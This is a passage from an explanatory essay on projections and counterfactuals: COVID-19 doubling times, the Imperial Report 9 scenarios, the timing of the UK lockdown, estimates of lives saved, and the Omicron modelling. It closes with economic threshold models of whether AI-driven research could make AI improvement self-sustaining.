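| Doubling time | Growth during a 21-day lag | Implied infections by 12 March | Same, if the lag varies between patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 128 times | 142,000 | 54,000 |
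| 5 days | 18 times | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| 7 days | 8 times | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The last column is more realistic because some patients die within two weeks. In a fast-growing epidemic, they make up a large share of the early deaths because recent infections far outnumber old ones. If the lag has a standard deviation of seven days and infections double every three days, the hidden growth is about 50-fold instead of 128-fold.

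At a press conference on 12 March, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, suggested that between 5,000 and 10,000 people in the country might have the virus. That was about ten times the confirmed count, so he was aware of the undetected cases. But his estimate fits the number of deaths only if infections were doubling about once a week.

### How Report 9 worked

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published the best-known projection of the pandemic, *Report 9*, on 16 March. They adapted a simulation they had built for pandemic influenza. Its synthetic population matched census data on age, household size and where people lived. The program assigned children to schools and adults to workplaces at realistic commuting distances. Infected people could pass on the virus at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, and about a third of transmission happened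 in each setting.

The main inputs came from China. The team used a reproduction number of 2.4, with alternatives from 2.0 to 2.6, and a generation time of 6.5 days, which together give a doubling time of about five days. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital and 0.9% would die. They also assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need intensive care, for ten days on average, and that half of the intensive care patients would die. The team started the simulated epidemic in early January and adjusted the number of imported infections until the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March.

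Ferguson and colleagues represented each measure as a change in contacts. For household quarantine, for example, they assumed that half of affected households would comply for 14 days, cutting their contacts in the community by 75% but doubling contacts at home. They grouped combinations of measures into two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic while immunity built up, and suppression would push the reproduction number below 1 and hold it there until a vaccine arrived.

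| Strategy in Great Britain | Deaths | Peak intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Best mitigation, for about three months | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression, starting at 100 intensive care cases a week | 13,000 | 1,800 |
| Suppression, starting at 400 intensive care cases a week | 39,000 | 4,900 |

Great Britain could provide about 5,000 critical care beds in an emergency. For the United States, the Imperial College model projected 2.2 million deaths with no measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation.

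The projected 510,000 deaths are very close to the rough product that anyone could have worked out in February. The simulation was more useful for comparing measures, where the results were less obvious. The best mitigation combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70, and cut projected deaths by 49%. With schools and universities also closed, projected deaths fell by only 29%. The closures prevented infections for three months, so more people lacked immunity when the restrictions ended, and a second wave followed.

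Suppression would also have imposed a heavy burden, with social distancing in force for more than 70% of the time over two years in the table's suppression rows. Ferguson and colleagues explicitly left out the economic and ethical consequences, so their model couldn't be used to judge whether suppression was worthwhile. The model also had no scenario for mass testing and contact tracing, which was then working in South Korea. They discussed that approach as something to adopt once case numbers had fallen.

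Imperial College London researchers wrote in Report 9 that they had concluded only in the previous few days that mitigation would fail. Planners had assumed half as much demand for intensive care until data arrived from Italy and British hospitals, and the health service had only just become clear about how many beds it could add. Even at the planners' lower estimate, the best mitigation strategy would have needed about four times the available beds.

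The figure of 510,000 deaths was a projection for a case that the report itself called unlikely, much like Hansen's Scenario A, though critics have since treated it as a failed forecast. The suppression scenarios are a harder test of the model, and they were too optimistic. Depending on the inputs, they projected between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths over two years, whereas the UK had counted 227,000 by 2023, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. However, the government didn't follow the report's rules for when to restart restrictions, and the scenarios didn't include more contagious variants.

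Others doubted the software. The team later released it as *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon), and an independent checker certified that the results tables could be reproduced. This rules out one kind of error, but it doesn't show that the inputs were right. One of those inputs was causing problems in London that week.

### Britain from 12 to 23 March

On 12 March the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days. Vallance thought the country was about four weeks behind Italy. The next day the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the government, recognised that the modellers had been using data five to seven days old and that Britain was further along than they had thought. By then it was clear that there were several times as many cases as estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's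 *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

On 14 March, nine days before the lockdown, Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, wrote to colleagues that the government had to act two to three weeks before hospitals reached their limit, because people already infected would keep arriving. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, replied that he broadly agreed. Their exchange, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that at least two of the people closest to the decision understood the lag between infection and hospital admission.

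On 16 March, Johnson asked everyone to avoid pubs, unnecessary travel and non-essential contact, and asked whole households to isolate if one member fell ill. The minutes of that day's *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus* put new infections at possibly 5,000 to 10,000 a day, with great uncertainty. Four days earlier, the same range had been the estimate for total infections. If infections were doubling every five days, 5,000 to 10,000 new ones a day would imply a total of 36,000 to 72,000. Four days of growth at that rate would have raised the earlier total to at most 17,000, so most of the increase came from correcting the estimate.

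SAGE still thought that cases were doubling every five to six days. Whitty used the same figure in a paper for Johnson on 18 March, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. London had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them. Three doublings would fill them all, so Whitty warned that London would run out in 15 days. Since that is simply three times the doubling time, each new estimate changed the deadline:

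| Date | Estimate | Doubling time | Time for 100 patients to become 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | SAGE | 5–6 days | 15–18 days |
| 19 March | London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 7 days (range 4–40) | 21 days (12–120) |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling group | 3–5 days | 9–15 days |
| 23 March | SAGE | 3–4 days | 9–12 days |

The last two estimates are for intensive care patients, and the others are for the epidemic as a whole. The London School's estimate is from Jombart, Jit and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 ICU demand in England*, and its range shows how uncertain it was. The modelling group SPI-M-O reported in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, and that London would very likely run out of beds by the end of the month even if the government acted that day.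 Hospitals coped by opening many more beds. The final row comes from minutes in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, which also record an increase in the estimated reproduction number to between 2.6 and 2.8.

The advisers could have suspected a shorter doubling time earlier. Confirmed British cases had risen from 115 on 5 March to 590 a week later, doubling every three days. Wider testing might have explained some of that increase, so the advisers had a reason to prefer the slower figure from Wuhan. But that figure erred on the unsafe side, as with the critical masses at Los Alamos, and nobody had added a margin for the error.

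Ferguson and colleagues had advised acting before intensive care admissions for COVID-19 exceeded 200 a week. On 18 March, England admitted 70 such patients to intensive care or high-dependency beds, a rate of almost 500 a week. That day the government announced that schools would close on 20 March, and it closed pubs and restaurants on the 20th too. On 23 March, Johnson gave a televised address telling people to stay at home. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, 27 million people watched it.

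Hallett accepts an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. She mostly blames the four governments for failing to act on warnings they had. Cummings rejected her report and maintained that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing". The inquiry's findings support him on the early advice, since government scientists underestimated the speed of spread and at first advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. But ministers also knew the worst case, and according to Hallett they had no plan for a lockdown when they needed one.

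### Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

Early on 31 December 2019, a Taiwanese health official read an online rumour about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and inspectors began boarding flights from the city that day to check passengers. The government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before it found the first case. Within weeks it had linked health insurance records to travel records so that doctors could see where a patient had been, barred most visitors from China and begun rationing masks. It had built the command system after SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003. By 23 March 2020, Taiwan had 195 confirmed cases and two deaths, and its schools were open.

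In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. Tests had been scarce, so the country changed its laws to let officials approve new ones quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed COVID-19 cases, officials met medical companies and asked them to develop a test, and they approved the first one eight days later. Tests were available when a large outbreak surfaced in a church in Daegu in mid-February. New cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell to around 100 a day by the middle of March, without a national lockdown. By 12 March, South Korea had tested more than 200,000 people, while Britain, with a larger population, had tested fewer than 30,000. The tests shortened the detection lag, because health workers could find infected people days before any of them needed a hospital. South Koreans gave up some privacy, since investigators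 traced contacts through phone and bank card records.

New Zealand had less relevant experience and found its first case only on 28 February. It required all arrivals to isolate from 15 March, closed its border to most foreigners on the 19th and announced a lockdown on the 23rd, the same day as Britain. It had 102 confirmed cases and no deaths by then, while Britain had 6,650 cases and 335 deaths. Two cases that officials could not link to travel had suggested the virus was spreading locally. The Prime Minister, Jacinda Ardern, reasoned from a projection, noting that Italy had once had 102 cases too. The country's remoteness and population of five million made the policy easier, and the virus arrived late enough for her to see what had happened in Italy.

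Geography helped Taiwan and New Zealand, which are islands, and South Korea, whose only land border is closed. But Britain is also an island, though it had far more visitors than New Zealand. Acting early wasn't always enough. Singapore also responded quickly in January, but in April the virus spread through its crowded dormitories for migrant workers. Countries that acted early and did well are weak evidence of how much speed contributed to their success, since people tend to pick such examples after the outcomes are known. The examples do show that governments could act on what was known in January and February.

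### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists had known for decades that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining this kind of growth to them didn't help.

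Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, published two years later, summarised a model that fitted those answers. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

For an accurate person, β and α, a general upward correction, both equal 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs, while α varied from person to person. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step and reaches 22,000 after five more steps. Someone with a β of 0.20 and no upward correction would expect about 400.

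Timmers and Wagenaar then gave 35 students falling series, such as the amount of petrol a dollar buys as prices rise. The bias shrank considerably, and about a quarter of the students gave accurate answers.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments conducted with Americans in March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another, the researchers told half of the participants that people often underestimate such growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses improved, and they supported social distancing more than the others did.

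In the remaining experiment, all participants were told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them had to work up to that estimate in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher on average than those of the other participants, and this group was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024).

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the American study with 128 German politics students that November. Asking for stepwise estimates and giving a hint to keep doubling raised the average answer by 142%. Approval of limits on social contact also rose, but approval of closing restaurants and of compulsory masks hardly changed. They suspected that 10 to 15% of the American participants had answered carelessly, which would have inflated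 the earlier estimates. The method therefore seems to change people's arithmetic reliably, but to raise support for a narrower set of measures than the American study suggested.

In the German experiment, the correct answer was 1.6 million American cases by 9 April 2020, which is five doublings from 50,000 on 25 March. The actual count on 9 April was about 460,000, because much of the country had locked down.

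The way officials present growth also affects how well people estimate it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants underestimated epidemic curves most when the graph had a linear scale, and a logarithmic scale reduced the error. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss students how many cases a country with 974 would have after 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. Students told that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, while those told that cases were doubling every three days gave 256,000. Most students in both groups expected the others to guess too low, so knowing about the bias didn't prevent it.

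None of these experiments tested ministers or their advisers, and the bias explains public reluctance better than it explains the British advice. The modellers did the arithmetic correctly but used a doubling time that was too long. Starting from 974 cases, a five-day doubling time gives about 62,000 cases after 30 days. That is much further from the correct answer of about a million than the median guess of the students who had the right doubling time.

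## Estimates of what earlier COVID-19 action would have changed, 2020 to 2025

Britain's public inquiry attributed 23,000 deaths to locking down a week late, or 48% of England's first-wave deaths up to 1 July 2020. Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, added that the lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary, if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner.

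Both claims are counterfactual estimates of what would have happened under a different decision. They concern the past, but they depend on models as projections do, because no one can observe the outcome of a decision that wasn't made.

### Where the 23,000 came from

The figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). Their group at Imperial College London, which included Neil Ferguson, simulated the epidemic in seven English regions. They adjusted how readily the virus spread until the simulated deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys matched the real ones. They estimated a reproduction number of 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in the middle of the lockdown.

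When the simulation was rerun with the measures a week earlier, deaths by 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Acting a week earlier could therefore have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Moving the lockdown a week later raised deaths to 132,800. Because the epidemic was growing exponentially, a week's delay would have added more than three times as many deaths as a week's head start would have prevented.

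One can check the size of such results without a simulation. If infections double every d days until the measures stop them, starting a week earlier prevents a share of

1 − 2^(−7/d)

In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson retrospectively put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 at 3.7 to 4.2 days, which implies a reduction of 69 to 73% from acting one week earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a simpler study of England, estimated that acting a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It estimated 93% fewer cases for measures two weeks earlier, the same as applying the 74% reduction twice. Knock and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction than the doubling-time formula gives, probably in part because they found that the virus kept spreading in care homes after the lockdown had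 brought it under control elsewhere.

The inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling had "established" the 48% reduction, and attributed all of it to the compulsory lockdown. The statistics regulator objected to both points in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), noting that the wording hid the uncertainty and that Ferguson had confirmed that the simulation moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, along with the lockdown. People in the simulation therefore began keeping apart on 9 March, before a week in which real infections roughly tripled. A lockdown on 16 March without earlier voluntary measures would have come after that growth and would presumably have saved fewer than 23,000 people.

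Connah (2026), replying for the inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, wrote that the word "established" was too definitive, but that the finding rested on all the evidence and still stood. He is right that the general finding doesn't depend on this number, since acting earlier saves many lives in any epidemic that doubles every few days. But the inquiry applied the number to a different decision from the one that was modelled. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford went further and accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

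### American counties

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University made the best-known American estimate in 2020. They modelled the spread of the virus within and between more than 3,000 counties, using commuting data, and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May. Then they moved each county's fall in transmission to an earlier date in the model.

In the version released that May, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the country's 65,000 reported deaths, or 55%. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%. (The journal version lowered the estimates somewhat.) The effect was greatest where the epidemic had grown fastest. In the New York metropolitan area, acting a week earlier would have cut deaths from 21,800 to fewer than 4,300.

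Pei and his colleagues also simulated what would happen after counties reopened, and found a much larger rebound if officials took an extra week or two to respond to a new rise in cases. The researchers called their scenarios idealised and warned that people who were not yet aware of the danger might have been slower to comply.

### What people did without orders

Many people stayed at home before governments ordered them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020, and compared neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. Shopping trips are an imperfect guide to infections, and an order in one county may also alarm people in the next. Still, these data suggest that the orders did not cause the whole fall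 in transmission.

Because of how they are built, the models can easily attribute a fall in transmission to lockdown even if it began earlier. Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change only at the dates of major policy changes. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* divides the British epidemic into periods before, during and after lockdown, each with its own reproduction number. Its simulated deaths match the recorded ones well, with only three days outside the 95% range. But the time from infection to death varies by weeks, so the deaths on any one day come from infections on many days. A sudden drop in transmission on 23 March and a gradual one that began a week earlier can produce nearly the same curve of deaths, so a good fit doesn't show which happened.

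Another Imperial College study estimated in 2020 that interventions had saved three million lives in eleven European countries, and it attributed most of the fall in transmission to lockdowns. But transmission also fell in Sweden, which had no lockdown. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues pointed out that the model attributed Sweden's fall to its ban on public events, which was assigned a far larger effect than the same kind of ban in other countries.

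In 2021 the statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit tested Knock and colleagues' assumption by rebuilding the model so that transmission could change smoothly at any time. They also corrected some of the delays between infection, symptoms and hospital. In the rebuilt model, the reproduction number probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model was not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

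Wood and Wit's criticism weakens the claim that the compulsory lockdown turned the epidemic around more than the claim that acting a week earlier would have mattered. If the advice of 16 March caused most of the fall in infections, giving it on 9 March would still have prevented a great many, provided that people had followed it. It is uncertain whether they would have, because the news from Italy and the rising number of deaths at home helped persuade them.

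The inquiry took its 23,000 figure from Knock and colleagues, who found that only national lockdowns consistently pushed the reproduction number below 1. That finding fits poorly with Hallett's other suggestion, that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Her suggestion is more plausible if Wood and Wit are right and the finding is wrong.

### A study that found almost no effect

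In January 2022 the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled earlier studies of the first wave and concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2% on average. In a later version, they raised this to 3.2%. They were comparing stricter policies with policies based mainly on recommendations, so the result means that compulsion added little to what people were already doing, not that keeping apart was useless.

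Epidemiologists criticised the study heavily. Samir Bhatt objected that it defined a lockdown as any compulsory measure, so a mask rule alone would count as one. Seth Flaxman objected that it excluded studies based on models of disease transmission. One study largely determined the 0.2% average, and the economists' figure excluding that study was 3.5%.

Comparisons between countries are also weak because governments tend to impose the strictest rules where the outbreak is worst, so strict rules and many deaths go together even if the rules work. Excluding the transmission models is more defensible, since those models often assume much of what they are supposed to measure. But Herby and his colleagues also left out studies of when governments acted, so even if their average were right, we could learn little from it about the value of acting a week earlier in March.

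### Deaths prevented or postponed

Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. The reproduction number was 0.88 in the second lockdown, and they estimated that it would have been 1.05 without immunity from first-wave infections. The BBC points out that the inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll for the pandemic as a whole.

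But catching the virus later was safer. By their estimate, the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% at the end of it, as doctors learned to treat the disease and hospitals came under less strain. Suppose that every infection prevented in March had merely happened later in 2020. Of the 23,000 people, about

23,000 × 0.79 / 1.00 ≈ 18,000

would still have died, and 5,000 would have lived. That is a pessimistic case, because vaccination began in December 2020, and anyone who avoided the virus until after their injections faced a much smaller risk.

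Sweden's record is some evidence that early action postponed some deaths rather than preventing them. By July 2020, Sweden had about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway. In later comparisons of deaths from all causes through 2022, the gap was far narrower, and by some methods Sweden did better. These comparisons depend heavily on the choice of baseline, but they suggest that first-wave totals, which all the estimates above measure, exaggerate what a country ultimately gains by acting early.

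### The costs that the models left out

None of these simulations included the effects of lockdowns on schooling, mental health, other medical care or the economy. Hallett acknowledged "lasting scars" of this kind. UnHerd (2025) called it inexcusable that the inquiry had ignored published cost-benefit studies, and cited the Canadian economist Douglas Allen, who thought lockdown might prove one of the greatest policy failures of peacetime.

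Allen's calculation is less solid than that verdict. He estimated that the costs of lockdown in Canada were between 3.6 and 282 times the benefits. The range is so wide because he used two extreme assumptions about how many deaths lockdowns prevented, which is the point in dispute. His cost estimate relies on a guess about how much of their lives people would give up to avoid living under restrictions.

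The British Treasury values a year of life in good health at about £70,000. If each person who died had lost ten such years, preventing 23,000 deaths through one more week of restrictions would be worth £16 billion. In April 2020, British output was about a quarter below its February level, a loss of roughly £10 billion a week, some of which would have occurred without any orders. The extra week therefore looks worthwhile at the central estimate, but not at the low end of the range, where preventing 10,000 deaths would be worth £7 billion. Lost schooling would also count against the extra week.

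An earlier lockdown need not have been longer. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that if measures had begun a week earlier, 35 days of full lockdown would have brought infections down to the level that actually took 69 days to reach. If ministers had reopened at that level, acting early would have reduced both deaths and economic damage, so that damage is a better argument against locking down at all than against locking down sooner.

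### The Omicron scenarios

The estimates so far suggest that governments acted too late. In December 2021 British modellers produced projections that turned out too high, and this time the government mostly waited.

The new Omicron variant was spreading quickly. Slides in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence show 93,045 new cases reported in a day, with a genetic marker for Omicron in 54% of classifiable cases in England and 81% in London. They also set out options for further restrictions. England had just adopted "Plan B", which meant working from home, more mask-wearing, and proof of vaccination or a negative test at large events.

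On 11 December a group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios for England with no measures beyond Plan B. The group varied how well Omicron escaped immunity and how well boosters worked, but assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta, the previous variant. A week later, the government's modelling group SPI-M-O released scenarios for daily deaths.

| Measure | Lowest scenario | Highest scenario | What happened |
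|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hospital admissions a day, England | over 2,000 | about twice the January 2021 peak | a little over 2,000 |
| Deaths from December to April, England | 24,700 | 74,900 | probably somewhat over 20,000 |
| Peak deaths a day | 600 | 6,000 | under 300 (UK, weekly average) |

The figure for deaths from December to April is rough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counts more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 across the United Kingdom from November 2021 to June 2022, and England has about five-sixths of the population.

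The cabinet met on 20 December, and Boris Johnson decided against further restrictions in England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland brought in some after Christmas. England kept Plan B until late January and did not lock down.

The main error was the assumed severity. Later research found that people infected with Omicron were less than half as likely to need a hospital as those with Delta, and about a third as likely to die. Doctors in South Africa had reported mild illness since November, but South Africans were younger and many had already been infected, so British scientists hesitated to rely on those reports. The Spectator's *The Covid Inquiry is a case study in how not to learn* says Ferguson warned that Omicron was no less deadly. But his group reported on 16 December only that it had found no evidence of a difference, with very few hospital cases to go on. Six days later, with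 more data, it reported a lower risk of a hospital stay.

The choice of scenarios also affected the range of projections. When The Spectator's editor asked why none of the scenarios assumed a milder virus, Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, answered that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had to decide something. Modelling those situations is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but it left some plausible outcomes below the bottom of the range, so ministers or journalists who read the range as a forecast would have been misled.

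Johnson's decision turned out well, and the act-or-wait comparison partly supports it, because evidence from hospitals would soon show how severe Omicron was. But it was still a gamble, since infections doubling every two and a half days would more than double in three days and grow sevenfold in a week. The inquiry found that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. It also criticised all four governments for having no detailed plan for a variant that escaped immunity.

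### Why a successful response leaves so little evidence

If Johnson had ordered a lockdown on 20 December, deaths would still have stayed low, mainly because Omicron was milder than Delta. Modellers who still assumed Delta's severity could have calculated that the lockdown saved tens of thousands of lives, and the low death count that winter would have been consistent with their estimate. Only a separate measurement, such as the share of infected people who needed hospital care, could have revealed the mistake.

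The same difficulty affects any early precaution that works. Few people die whether the precaution stopped a real danger or there was no danger to stop. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a one-in-five chance the danger was real, and who learns only that few people died, has no reason to change that estimate.

Comparison with places that did not act, or acted later, can help show what an intervention changed. Swine flu disappeared in 1976 from countries that vaccinated nobody, so we know the American vaccination campaign did not stop a pandemic. New Zealand had only about 25 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and the evidence that its lockdown prevented many more comes largely from places that acted later, such as northern Italy, New York and Britain. If every government had stopped the virus in time, the projection of 510,000 British deaths would have been just as sound, but with far less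 evidence to support it.

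## Threshold models of AI improving AI, 2013 to 2026

Epidemiologists estimated the reproduction number of COVID-19 within weeks of the first confirmed cases, partly by tracing who had infected whom. Researchers cannot trace the feedback loop in AI research that way. They first had to define an equivalent of the reproduction number, and they are still looking for data good enough to estimate it.

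In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated AI improving AI as a problem of returns on investment, asking how much additional cognitive work an AI system gets back when it spends cognitive work on better algorithms or faster computers. He used Fermi's nuclear pile to illustrate the possible answers, but said he was not arguing by analogy.

If k is well below 1, improvement fizzles out. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, so the return on an amount of work w might grow only as log(w). A thousand units of work would then yield about 7, and reinvesting those 7 would raise the yield by 0.1 percent. If k is slightly above 1, as it arguably is for the world economy, AI would gradually speed up growth and people would have some chance to react. Explosive growth would need k far above 1 and quick reinvestment. Yudkowsky called an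 AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains quickly, without first building new chip factories.

The explosive case therefore depended on both the generation time and the size of the return. Yudkowsky doubted anyone could locate the threshold as exactly as Fermi had, because nobody understood possible AI designs as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He hoped people could at least find out whether a threshold lay ahead.

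### Does twice the research produce twice the software?

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a future in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the problem to whether doubling the research effort on algorithms would at least double their quality. In most of these models, quality means efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

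The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the efficiency of the software and R is the research effort, then

improvement per year = R^p × A^(1 − b)

The exponent p is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent b is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A, so yearly improvement is proportional to A^(1 + p − b). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(p − b). It rises as the software improves only if p is greater than b, or

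r = p / b > 1

This r is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.2 and p is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before, and the growth rate doubles only after six doublings, when the software is 64 times as efficient. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

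The range is wide because the data are poor, as Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain. One can measure research effort by counting papers about language models, but that misses ideas from other fields. For example, today's language models use "residual connections", which came largely from work on image recognition. One can instead count the staff and computing power at a leading company, but that misses academic research. Paper counts gave central estimates above 1, but with very large uncertainties. For the company-based estimate, Ho and Whitfill used continuous yearly growth rates of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing power two-thirds of the weight:

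r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is so close to 1 that modest errors in any of the inputs would move it across the threshold.

### The elasticity condition

Eth and Davidson's question assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived a condition that also applies while people still do much of the work. They express it in elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

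They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency rises, even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. The growth rate is

improvement per year / A

If A rises by 1%, the denominator rises by 1%, so the growth rate increases only if yearly improvement rises by more than 1%. Improvement can respond in two ways. Past discoveries may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and the elasticity d measures this direct effect. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, with elasticity c, and more capable AI speeds up improvement, with elasticity s. A 1% rise in A therefore raises capability by c%, which raises yearly improvement by s × c%. Adding the two effects gives the condition

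d + s × c > 1

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect (d) is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research. For the total to exceed 1, the loop through AI capability (s × c) has to make up the difference. If d were 0.4, s × c would have to exceed 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues then split s in two: how strongly AI capability raises research effort (u), and how strongly research effort raises improvement (p, as in Jones's model). Rearranging the condition gives

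p / (1 − d) × u × c > 1

The first term is Eth and Davidson's r, because 1 − d equals b. In their scenario, software that is 1% more efficient provides 1% more research effort, so u × c = 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Among existing models, 2.7 times as much training computation goes with a score about 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, which makes c equal to 6.5. The condition is then

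u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, successive models from Anthropic.

To estimate the actual figure, they started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster, while staff whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

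4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point, so the loop does not seem to have been strong enough to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and the 9% could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean about 4% per point. The gain also applies only to people's work, which is just one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the later points may have been worth more. If the first eight points had made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight had brought the total to four times, each of the later points would have been worth about 13%.

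The 15% threshold is no more certain. One published estimate, which includes every stage of development, is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. That would put r at about 2.1 and the threshold at about 7%, below the 9%. Another estimate is 2.5-fold a year for the main stage of training at the largest scale, which would put the threshold at about 18%. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but progress has not sped up, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

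As a cross-check, another of their formulas treats AI as a research workforce whose value depends on its size and quality. In this formula, u equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much quality matters. Work from 2023 implies a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. At the higher value, a lab would need to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the lower value, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short. Labs don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. That suggests the loop is further from the threshold than 9% implies, unless the 2023 figures are out of date.

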